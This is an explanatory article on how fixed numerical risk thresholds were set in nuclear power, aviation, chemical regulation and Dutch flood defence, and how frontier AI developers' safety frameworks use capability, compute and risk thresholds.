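# Fixed numerical risk thresholds in hazardous industries and in frontier AI safety frameworks

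## What is a numerical risk threshold?

A numerical risk threshold is a number, fixed in advance, that marks how much risk from an activity is too much. Regulators of nuclear power stations, aircraft and other hazardous technologies have used such numbers for decades, usually as a probability per year or per hour of flight. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have published their own thresholds, and governments have written others into law. Most AI thresholds concern what a model can do or how much computation went into it, and few are probabilities of harm.

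In everyday speech, "risk" can mean either the chance of a bad event or how bad the event would be. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for the general public from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a horse galloping at a high fence. An onlooker who calls that risky may mean only that a fall would be nasty, not that it is likely. For regulation, HSE considers chance and consequences together. It defines risk more strictly as the probability that a specified undesirable event will occur in a specified period or situation, so a risk is never just a single quantity.

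The figure also has to specify whose risk it measures. HSE points out that it would be meaningless to give the national average risk of dying in a hang-glider as 1 in 20 million, since almost nobody goes hang-gliding. HSE's table gives a risk of about 1 in 670 a year for people who do.

### Individual and societal risk

*Individual risk* is the probability that a hazard kills a particular exposed person during one year (Haugen and Rausand, *Risk Assessment*). To estimate it for a chemical plant or a reactor, analysts imagine a person at a given spot nearby. They estimate how often each important kind of failure will occur, how much gas or radioactivity it would release, where the wind would carry the release and whether the person would be indoors. Then they add up the chances of harm from all the failures.

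Even a count of deaths involves a choice about severity. Radiation mostly kills through cancers that appear decades later, and HSE estimated that such a death typically shortens life by about 15 years, compared with about 35 for an accidental death. One could therefore count a radiation death as 15/35, or 0.43, of an accidental one. HSE's headline comparisons count the two equally, which makes radiation look somewhat worse than it is.

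Individual risk does not depend on how many people live nearby. If ten people live around one plant and ten thousand around another, and each person faces the same one-in-a-million yearly risk, the two plants have identical individual risks, but the second will on average kill a thousand times as many people. *Societal risk* reflects this difference because it is the yearly probability of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. For instance, HSE put the worldwide frequency of chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths at about 0.25 a year, or one every four years. Ideally, HSE wanted societal risk to include much more than deaths, such as abandoned land, lost electricity and political shock, each with its own probability. In practice, it used deaths as a limited but still useful measure.

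Societal risk is usually shown on a chart called an F–N diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, F (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Each point on a plant's curve gives the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. The curve cannot rise from left to right, because every accident that kills a hundred people also counts among those that kill at least ten. To set a threshold, a regulator draws a sloping line across the chart and requires the curve to stay below it.

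Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100 years, 100 or more once in 1,000 years, and 1,000 or more once in 10,000 years. A plant's calculated frequencies at those three points are once in 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 years. The plant is well within the limit at 10 deaths and within it at 100, but exceeds it at 1,000. A steeper line would be even stricter about the largest accidents. One reason to want a steeper line is that, as HSE observes, people tend to take a single event with many deaths more seriously than the same number of deaths one at a time.

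### What a small yearly number adds up to

For a single plant, an accident risk of 1 in 10,000 per year is small, amounting to about 0.4 per cent over a working life of 40 years. If 400 such plants each run for 40 years, they accumulate 16,000 plant-years, and the expected number of accidents is 1.6. The chance of no accident is 0.9999^16,000, or about 20 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 80 per cent, and the chance of two or more is a little under 50 per cent. To reduce the chance of an accident at any of the 400 plants in those 40 years to 1 in 100, each plant would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.6 million.

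This calculation assumes that the plants fail independently of one another, which may not be true if they share a design. Suppose the design is equally likely to be sound, with no chance of an accident, or flawed, with a chance of 2 in 10,000 per plant per year. The average chance is still 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of accidents is still 1.6, but the chance of at least one accident drops to about 48 per cent. If the design is flawed, however, the expected number of accidents rises to 3.2.

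HSE likewise argued that the risk from the "whole family of plants" matters, not just the risk from one reactor. In 1988 it therefore judged what risk would be just tolerable for an entire programme of modern reactors. In its 1992 revision, HSE instead applied the limit to a major accident at any one plant, arguing that decisions about new stations come one at a time and that nobody could yet know the risks of future designs. A limit per plant is easier to administer, but it lets the total risk grow with every plant built.

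### Targets, limits and triggers

"Threshold" can mean at least three different things, and eCFR's *§ 141.2 Definitions*, part of the US drinking water regulations, includes all three. A *target* is a level to aim at. For drinking water, this is the "maximum contaminant level goal", a nonenforceable level at which no known or anticipated harm to health would occur, with a margin of safety. A *limit* is a level not to exceed. The regulations call this the "maximum contaminant level", the most of a contaminant that water delivered to any user may contain. A *trigger* is a level at which somebody has to act. The "action level" for lead is 0.010 milligrams per litre, and if a tap sample exceeds it, the water supplier must assess that site. Finding such a sample doesn't put the supplier in violation of the rules, but ignoring it does.

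A number's name does not reliably show which of these it is. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the handbook for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets "numerical targets", each with an upper figure called a basic safety level. Two of the upper figures are legal limits on radiation dose, and an operator that exceeds one must restore compliance. The others are triggers for inspectors to press the operator for improvements and consider shutting the plant down. Inspectors may still accept continued operation if the operator can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term.

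Even when a risk is below the upper figure, British law requires the operator to keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This duty is known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE therefore calls a risk in this region "tolerable", meaning that people will live with it for some benefit while it stays under review. It reserves "acceptable" for a risk people would take more or less as it is.

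In a later consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed replacing the term "numerical targets" with "risk indicators". It would also rename the lower figures from "basic safety objectives" to "regulatory focus levels", below which inspectors no longer seek improvements. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), says these levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". The consultation closed on 18 September, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), and the final version is due in December.

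A threshold needs a quantity, a way to measure it and a consequence for crossing it. In an easy case such as lead in water, the quantity is a concentration, a laboratory can measure it in a sample from the tap, and a result above the threshold leads to an assessment. Without a consequence, a number is only a statistic, such as the yearly chance of death by lightning in Britain, which is about 1 in 10 million and doesn't require anyone to act.

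Measurement is the harder part when a threshold limits the probability of a rare disaster. There is nothing to sample, so someone has to calculate the probability, and the method of calculation becomes part of the threshold. In its 2026 draft, ONR asks for realistic, best-estimate calculations because the figures in its framework came from actual industrial experience, and a deliberately pessimistic calculation would make a plant look worse by comparison than it is. ONR says more bluntly in the 2014 handbook that shifting an estimate slightly across the line "does not make an unsafe situation safe, or a safe one unsafe", so inspectors should not get drawn into arguments about whether better data or an amended calculation could bring an estimate just under the target.

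### Thresholds for AI

For AI, the main disagreement is over which quantity to use. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes three main kinds of threshold.

*Risk thresholds* set explicit limits on the estimated risk from deploying a model, typically as a likelihood of a given amount of harm, such as deaths or economic damage. They correspond directly to the industrial numbers above. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. That likelihood is hard to estimate. Aviation has long records and well-understood failures to work from, as the Forum notes, while AI developers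 have little historical data and may face kinds of failure nobody has seen.

A *capability threshold* is a specific ability at which a model, without mitigating measures, may pose an unacceptable risk to society. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. By early 2025, capability thresholds had become the most common kind of threshold in developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for managing severe risks. But risk also depends on how many people would want to misuse the model and how well prepared society is, and capability thresholds don't account for either.

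*Compute thresholds* are based on the computational resources used to train a model. Developers can count these fairly exactly and forecast them before training begins. However, compute is only loosely linked to harm. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, but better algorithms can yield a dangerous model from less computation, and many large models may be harmless. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

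Generally, the closer a quantity is to the harm itself, the harder it is to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards. They consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions, if risk estimates ever become good enough. The terms are not yet used consistently. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" to mean what were really capability thresholds.

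A capability threshold is usually part of an *if-then commitment*, a promise to apply stated safeguards or halt if a model reaches the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the "if" is a tripwire capability, the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model until it can, which probably means pausing further development as the tripwire comes near.

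Part of the attraction is that people who disagree about when or whether such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. Evaluators can't run the real experiment, so they set easier tasks instead. A developer can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the tripwire capability is near, before it is clearly present. This approach still involves judgments about probability, because somebody has to decide what "substantial", "reliably" and "highly unlikely" mean.

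Company frameworks often have two such decisions in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first asks whether the model has the dangerous ability. If it does, the developer asks whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to deploy the model or train it further. The answer to the second question depends on the baseline. If the baseline is fixed, for example at the state of the world in 2023, the standard stays the same whatever other developers do. Developers can instead measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from other developers' models. Marginal risk adjusts to a changing world, but the Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. The risks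 add up much as they do for the 400 plants, except that each new model can also raise the baseline for the next.

A company with a finished model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues see a limit chosen beforehand as a check on this motivated reasoning. Setting the limit early also leaves time to prepare safeguards against biological or cyber misuse, which the Frontier Model Forum notes can take a long time. But Koessler and colleagues concede that a fixed limit increases the temptation to produce low estimates, and ONR warned its inspectors against small, convenient revisions of this sort. Whoever set the limit can usually change it, too. This raises the question of when fixing a number in advance makes decisions safer and when the number is likely to be changed instead.

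## Where do the safety numbers in hazardous industries come from?

Most regulators set their numbers by comparing a hazard with risks people already face, by dividing up a total they considered tolerable, or by borrowing a figure from another field. Some also work from the cost of saving a life. All these methods mix measurement with judgment. A regulator can count road deaths or plane crashes, but must then judge how many more a new hazard should be allowed to add.

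### US nuclear power and everyday risk

For decades, American nuclear regulators relied on cautious designs, containment buildings and remote sites to ensure that a plant posed "no undue risk", without calculating how much risk remained. They had no method for calculating it until 1975, when a government study estimated the accident risks of the common water-cooled reactors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces the proposals from then until the final policy of August 1986.

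The policy's two main goals are qualitative. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The risk to society should not add significantly to other risks, and should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity. The NRC needed numbers to check whether plants met these goals.

The NRC based its limit for prompt deaths on an American's chance of dying in any other kind of accident, which is about 5 in 10,000 a year. It allowed reactor accidents to add at most 0.1 per cent to this, or 5 in 10 million a year. It applied the limit to the average person within a mile of the site boundary, where it calculated that the risk of prompt death was greatest. For cancer, the background risk of death is about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the same 0.1 per cent gives a limit of 2 in a million a year, which the NRC averaged over everyone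 within 10 miles.

The background death rates are measured, but the NRC chose the 0.1 per cent by judgment. It considered the figure low enough that people living or working near a plant "would have no special concern". It added that a risk above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily be significant, so it did not regard the figure as the point where danger begins.

The distance is also a judgment. A trial version of the policy in 1983 averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. The NRC later reduced the distance to 10 miles, where most of the significant exposure would occur. The same plant has a higher average risk over the smaller area, so the change made the goal stricter even though the percentage stayed the same.

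Others started from similar comparisons and reached quite different limits. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, 50 times the NRC's figure for cancer, because people normally accept that much risk in everyday life. The NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. It proposed limiting delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant producing the same electricity to 10, the bottom of the coal range, with a goal of fewer than 2.

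### How core damage came to stand in for deaths

The health goals are hard to use because an analyst has to trace each possible accident from the reactor core to deaths outside the plant. The later steps are especially uncertain, and some depend more on the site than on the reactor. Regulators wanted a simpler number for the plant itself, so they used the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core.

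A limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year had already been suggested, for several different reasons. The Advisory Committee proposed it in 1980 as a goal for large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee doubted that anyone could confidently demonstrate a much lower frequency, because earthquakes, sabotage and other events could make several systems fail together. It therefore also wanted a separate limit on large releases after a melt. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only once in several decades across the whole fleet. At 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 200 reactors would have one about every 50 years. The reactor company General Atomic associated the same frequency with the projected lifetime of the entire US nuclear programme.

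The NRC included the number in its 1982 proposal and in the 1983 trial policy, where it ranked below the health goals. The final policy in 1986 left the number out and instead suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff spent several years trying to define "large". They gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent.

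The core damage number returned in 1990, when the commissioners called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention, though they did not want it imposed as a requirement. In 1997 the staff proposed to judge changes to existing plants by the frequency of core damage and of large early releases, which occur before people nearby can evacuate. The proposed guidelines were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases, and the staff would use them in place of the health goals.

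Multiplying these accident frequencies by the chance that an accident kills the average person nearby gives a yearly risk that can be compared with the health goals. Suppose a reactor's core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year and one in ten of those accidents causes a large early release, so the release frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year. The goal for prompt deaths, 5 in 10 million a year, is met if the average person within a mile has no more than a 5 per cent chance of being killed by the release. The cancer goal is met if the average person within 10 miles has no more than a 2 per cent chance of a fatal cancer from each core damage accident.

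Whether those conditions hold depends on the type of reactor, the containment and the evacuation. The NRC staff based the release guideline on existing risk assessments, which covered the water-cooled reactors then in operation. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a history of these measures by the think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance, therefore calls them "light water reactor surrogate risk objectives".

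The core damage limit came before the health goals, although it looks like a consequence of them. The Advisory Committee proposed 1 in 10,000 more than a year before the NRC proposed its 0.1 per cent health goals. Later calculations showed that the two were compatible for the reactors of the time, but not that 1 in 10,000 was the right limit. Core damage also causes harms that the health goals leave out, such as contaminated land.

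### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known number in aviation is the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for a *catastrophic failure condition*, a failure or combination of failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody observed this rate directly. British regulators derived it from a much higher accident rate while certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes this derivation.

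In the 1960s, British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million hours of flight. They estimated that roughly 10 per cent of these accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems. On that basis, all the systems on an aircraft together should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours.

At first the regulators applied that limit only to all catastrophic failure conditions combined. But to show that an aircraft met it, a manufacturer had to analyse every such condition and add up the results, which proved "onerous and somewhat impractical". The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit of one in 10 million equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

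Of these inputs, the accident rate is the closest to a measurement, though it is heavily rounded. The 10 per cent share is a rough estimate, and the hundred conditions are an assumption made for convenience. If the regulators had attributed 30 per cent of accidents to systems, the limit would have been three in a billion. If they had instead assumed a thousand conditions, it would have been one in 10 billion.

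In the FAA's current guidance, the allowed probability falls as the effect becomes more severe:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or distress and possible injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
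| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, "about" means that the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the stated figure, and sometimes more. That seems sensible given the limit's rough origins.

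Dividing the total into equal shares made the rule workable, but the rule no longer limited the total. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would pass every check with three times the total risk the British regulators intended. The legal requirement behind the number is that each catastrophic condition be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose a thousand aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. One condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times, which fits the definition, but a hundred such conditions would be expected to produce six catastrophes.

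In practice, many failure conditions may be well below the limit. The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated figure of one in a billion is not enough to show that it is extremely improbable. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

The probability values have not changed since Concorde. The FAA keeps them because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service. Its justification does not depend on modern aircraft still having a hundred catastrophic conditions or on systems still causing a tenth of accidents. The service record is decent evidence that the rules work together, but it does not show how much of the safety comes from the probability values and how much from the ban on catastrophic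 single failures.

### One in a million and the cranberry scare

In US chemical regulation, a common standard is that a substance should add no more than one in a million to a person's lifetime chance of developing cancer. Kathryn Kelly, a toxicology consultant, tried to find out where the number came from by searching the literature and running an informal telephone survey that included the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Greenpeace and two former heads of the EPA (*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, 1991). No official at an agency using the number knew its basis, and someone at a federal agency told her she shouldn't be asking. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another thought it came from pesticide law.

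Kelly eventually traced the number back to a 1959 scare over cranberries. Shortly before Thanksgiving that year, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in the American crop, and the health secretary advised people not to buy any. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute to help decide what amounts of such substances were safe. Nathan Mantel, a statistician there, had to work out how many laboratory animals a safety test would need.

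The number of animals needed to test whether a substance is safe depends on how "safe" is defined, because a test for a smaller risk requires more animals. In a 1961 article, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan assumed for the sake of discussion that "safe" meant a 1 in 100 million chance of developing cancer. Mantel said "We just pulled it out of a hat" when asked how they had chosen this figure.

The FDA needed a similar definition for drugs given to farm animals, especially DES, a growth promoter for cattle. The law allowed no residue of a cancer-causing drug in food, but no laboratory test can show that the amount is exactly zero, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive a test must be for a negative result to count as no residue. In 1973 it proposed Mantel and Bryan's threshold of 1 in 100 million. In its final rule in 1977, it instead used 1 in 1 million, which it considered the highest lifetime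 risk that was "essentially zero". The FDA had asked for comments on the threshold but received only two.

This number marked the point below which residue needed no further attention from regulators, and the FDA stated that it was not an acceptable level of residue. As other agencies took up risk assessment, however, they borrowed the number and often treated it as the most risk they could accept. Kelly gives the analogy of a car that no instrument could show to be completely stationary. Regulators might treat 1 mile per hour as good enough, but it would be a mistake to then make that the speed limit on motorways.

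Kelly found no published EPA regulation or guideline that defined acceptable risk as one in a million. The EPA's 1990 rules for hazardous waste sites gave a range of "generally acceptable" risk from 1 in 10,000 down to one in a million, and treated the lower end as a "point of departure" for setting a target. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the rules explained that a single strict figure would have excluded many possible clean-up methods before anyone could compare them. For arsenic alone, the target risks in different EPA regulations differed by a factor of a million.

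Kelly's paper is advocacy as well as history. Kelly considered the standard a waste of billions of dollars, and an informal survey cannot prove that nobody ever had a better reason for it. But the documents from 1961, 1973 and 1977 support the paper's main claim independently of the survey. They also show that Mantel and Bryan picked a number for illustration, and that the FDA separately chose to make it a hundred times less strict. An arbitrary origin doesn't make one in a million a bad limit, but anyone who uses it for waste sites needs a reason that applies there.

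Kelly also cites Travis and colleagues, who tried to infer a limit from what regulators had done. They estimated the risks in 132 federal decisions and concluded that the acceptable level in practice was about 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime. Someone exposed to the NRC's cancer limit of 2 in a million a year for 70 years would accumulate a risk of about 1.4 in 10,000, which is close to that level and about 140 times the chemical standard. The comparison with the chemical standard is rough, because the nuclear figure counts cancer deaths and the chemical one counts cases, but that difference alone can't explain a gap this large.

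### Britain's tolerability bands

HSE, the British safety regulator, set its limits after a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought that evaluations of risk should be based on public opinion, and that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked.

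HSE's scheme has two boundaries. A risk above the upper boundary, about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. A risk below the lower boundary, about 1 in a million a year for either group, is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

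These boundaries correspond to risks in a table that HSE compiled from British statistics. The yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups within relatively risky industries such as mining, so the limit for workers is close to the risk that the country already tolerated in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. The general risk of dying in a traffic accident was about 1 in 10,000, since more than 5,000 of some 57 million people died on the roads each year. The risk of dying at home in a gas fire or explosion was one in a million, which most people live with and rarely think about.

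The death rates are measurements, but choosing which to use as limits took judgment. The same table puts the risk from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100 a year, but nobody proposed that as a limit for factories. Climbers choose their risk and enjoy the activity. Workers have less choice but are paid, and people who live near a plant may have no say and little direct benefit. HSE observed that people demand very low levels of involuntary risk compared with the risks they accept for themselves. This is a reason for a stricter public limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should be ten times stricter rather than five or fifty.

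A worker who faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year for 40 years would have about a 4 per cent chance of being killed by the job. A 20-year-old man's yearly chance of dying from any cause was about 1 in 1,100, so a job at this limit would nearly double it. A yearly risk of one in a million would increase it by about 0.1 per cent. The NRC happened to choose the same percentage, but applied it separately to accidents and cancer.

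Britain's one in a million is the chance of death in one year, while the American chemical standard is the chance of developing cancer over a lifetime. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 70 in a million over 70 years, so a substance that just met the British figure could far exceed the American one. The chemical figure is also usually an upper-bound estimate, so the actual risk may be lower.

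Comparisons with everyday risk have another weakness, which is that everyday risk changes. If roads become safer, 1 in 10,000 no longer matches the risk of driving, and the regulator must either tighten the limit or find another reason for it. The NRC's goals have a similar problem. Its formal limit is a percentage of national death rates, so strictly speaking the yearly figures should rise and fall with those rates.

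The other is that people do not regard equal probabilities as equally tolerable. HSE acknowledged this, noting that people seem readier to tolerate sudden death from electricity at home than a more insidious hazard such as poisoning. It argued that experts could estimate a major risk but that the public should make the final decision about it, through open discussion and representative institutions. Accordingly, it published its limits for comment in 1988, defended them at another public inquiry and revised the document in 1992. The British bands are still a matter of judgment, but they were examined in public, which the American one-in-a-million standard never was.

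HSE said in 1992 that other industries were increasingly adopting its approach, but that the same limits need not apply to every hazard. In 2001, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses, it formally extended the framework beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which its inspectors use for sites with major accident hazards such as chemical plants, takes its three regions of risk from the nuclear document. Companies now widely use the 2001 document. Some safety consultants dislike the results, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

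## How do cost and policy shape a safety number?

A limit based on everyday risk, such as the chance of dying in a traffic accident, does not directly account for the cost of meeting it. Another approach is to add protection until any more would cost more than it is worth. Dutch mathematicians worked out this balance for sea dikes in the 1950s. British safety law uses a similar comparison but deliberately weights it towards safety.

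### The Dutch dike formula

On 1 February 1953, a North Sea flood broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission, to prevent another disaster. The Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, one of the commission's advisers, studied how high the dikes should be. Engineers had traditionally built them to withstand the highest flood on record. But a 1939 study of sea levels had found no practical upper limit, so any dike had some chance of overflowing, and somebody had to decide how small that chance should be.

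The mathematician van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, treated this as a problem of minimising a total cost. In the simplest version of his model, raising a dike costs a fixed amount k per metre, and a flood destroys everything behind it, worth V. The yearly flood probability p falls exponentially with height, at a rate a, so each extra metre divides it by the same factor. Money set aside now earns interest at a rate r, so an expected loss of pV every year for ever amounts to pV/r today. If X is the number of metres added and I is the fixed cost of starting work, the total to minimise is:

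I + kX + pV/r

A little more height costs k per metre. It also lowers p by ap per metre, which reduces the expected loss by apV/r per metre. Building higher is worthwhile as long as the saving exceeds the cost, so the best height is where the two are equal:

k = apV/r, which gives p = kr/(aV)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra metre of dike height costs 100 million euros, the interest rate is 4 per cent, a is 3 per metre and a flood would destroy 20 billion euros' worth of property. The best yearly flood probability is then (100 million × 0.04)/(3 × 20 billion), or 1 in 15,000. If the existing dike has a yearly flood probability of 1 in 300, it needs another 1.3 metres, which costs 130 million euros plus the fixed cost. This reduces the expected loss, in today's money, from about 1.7 billion euros to 33 million.

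Doubling either the building costs or the interest rate doubles the best flood probability from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 7,500, although the sea is no less dangerous. Doubling the value of the property halves the probability to 1 in 30,000. Each of these changes alters the best dike height by only 23 centimetres, because in this example that much extra height halves the chance of a flood. An engineer choosing a height can therefore use quite rough inputs, but the same errors matter more to anyone who treats the resulting probability as the right amount of risk.

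Van Dantzig acknowledged that his inputs were rough. Nobody had a suitable interest rate for a project lasting centuries, and he found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the rate at a haphazardly chosen moment. The land was also sinking relative to the sea, by perhaps 0.7 metres a century. When he took the most pessimistic reasonable value for every input, the dike had to be 6.73 metres high, but he considered about 6 metres sufficiently safe.

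Human lives were even harder to value. *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2017) describes the methods that van Dantzig and his colleague Kriens considered. One valued a life at the person's lifetime earnings minus their consumption, which gave a negative value for elderly people and nearly all women. Another used the sum for which the state insured senior civil servants when they flew, about 45,000 euros in modern currency. At that value, the lives lost in 1953 would have justified raising the south-western dikes by only 3 centimetres.

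Van Dantzig and Kriens instead doubled the material damage to cover deaths, social disruption and lost cultural treasures. If the whole addition were for deaths, it would value each life lost in 1953 at about 450,000 euros. Doubling the damage halves the accepted flood probability in the formula. Van Dantzig wrote that such a factor "cannot be determined on mathematical, statistical, or economic grounds" and that the responsible authorities had to choose it.

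### How the Dutch standards moved

The government then set an official standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for central Holland, the most populous and economically valuable part of the country. Other regions later got standards between 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 4,000. The stricter standard for central Holland fits the formula, since a flood there would destroy more.

The authorities seem to have used van Dantzig's method to set the number without simply adopting his answer. He estimated that at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, the sea has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exceeding about 5 metres, and only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of exceeding the 6 metres he considered sufficient. Only part of that extra metre was an allowance for sinking.

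River dikes received the loosest standard, 1 in 1,250. The government originally planned a stricter one, but relaxed it after people protested that the bigger dikes would cost too much and ruin houses and the riverside landscape. In the formula's terms, the protesters argued that the cost per metre should include the landscape, which would make it higher than the engineers' figure.

A fixed probability also becomes outdated as a country grows richer. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006), the economist Eijgenraam called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. Van Dantzig had allowed for growth, but his solution returned the dike to the same flood probability after each investment. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), Eijgenraam argued for controlling the expected yearly loss instead, which under some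 conditions should stay within a constant range. If the potential damage doubles, the flood probability should then roughly halve.

Van Dantzig used a growth rate of about 2 per cent a year, but the Dutch economy grew by 4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1980, more than tripling in size. If the value of the property behind a dike grew as fast and building costs stayed the same, a standard of 1 in 10,000 that was right in 1950 should have been stricter than 1 in 30,000 by 1980.

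A second Delta Commission later recommended making every standard ten times stricter. Economists tested the proposal with updated estimates of costs, damage and dike failures, and in 2011 they found it inefficient. Bos and Zwaneveld report that higher standards were worth their cost in only three critical regions. The government accepted this finding in 2014. The narrower plan saved 7.8 billion euros in investment and was still expected to reduce material damage and casualties by two-thirds.

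Since 2017, Dutch standards have combined this kind of calculation with a minimum level of protection for every individual behind a dike, but the two can conflict. In a hypothetical small polder, an area of low-lying land surrounded by dikes, a flood would do 200 million euros of damage, including an allowance for lives. If each metre of dike costs 10 million euros and the other inputs are the same as before, the formula gives a yearly flood probability of 1 in 1,500. If a flood would kill one resident in 20, each resident's yearly risk of dying in a flood is 1 in 30,000.

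Now suppose the minimum standard limits each person's risk to 1 in 100,000. The flood probability must then fall to 1 in 5,000, which requires raising the dike another 40 centimetres. This costs 4 million euros and prevents only 2.3 million euros of expected loss. The formula alone would not justify the extra height, but the minimum standard requires it.

### ALARP and the price of a life

In Britain, the rule for weighing cost against risk comes from the courts. The leading case on what is "reasonably practicable", *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway gave way. The court had to decide whether the coal board should have supported it. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to remove it, in money, time and trouble. The employer may refuse a precaution only if there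 is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The board lost because it had not shown this.

This is the ALARP duty, which requires more protection than van Dantzig's formula. He would stop raising the dike when another centimetre costs as much as it saves. If "gross disproportion" means a cost of ten times the benefit, the best flood probability in the invented example falls from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 150,000, which requires a dike 77 centimetres higher.

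Analysts use the *value of a statistical life* to compare money with deaths. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

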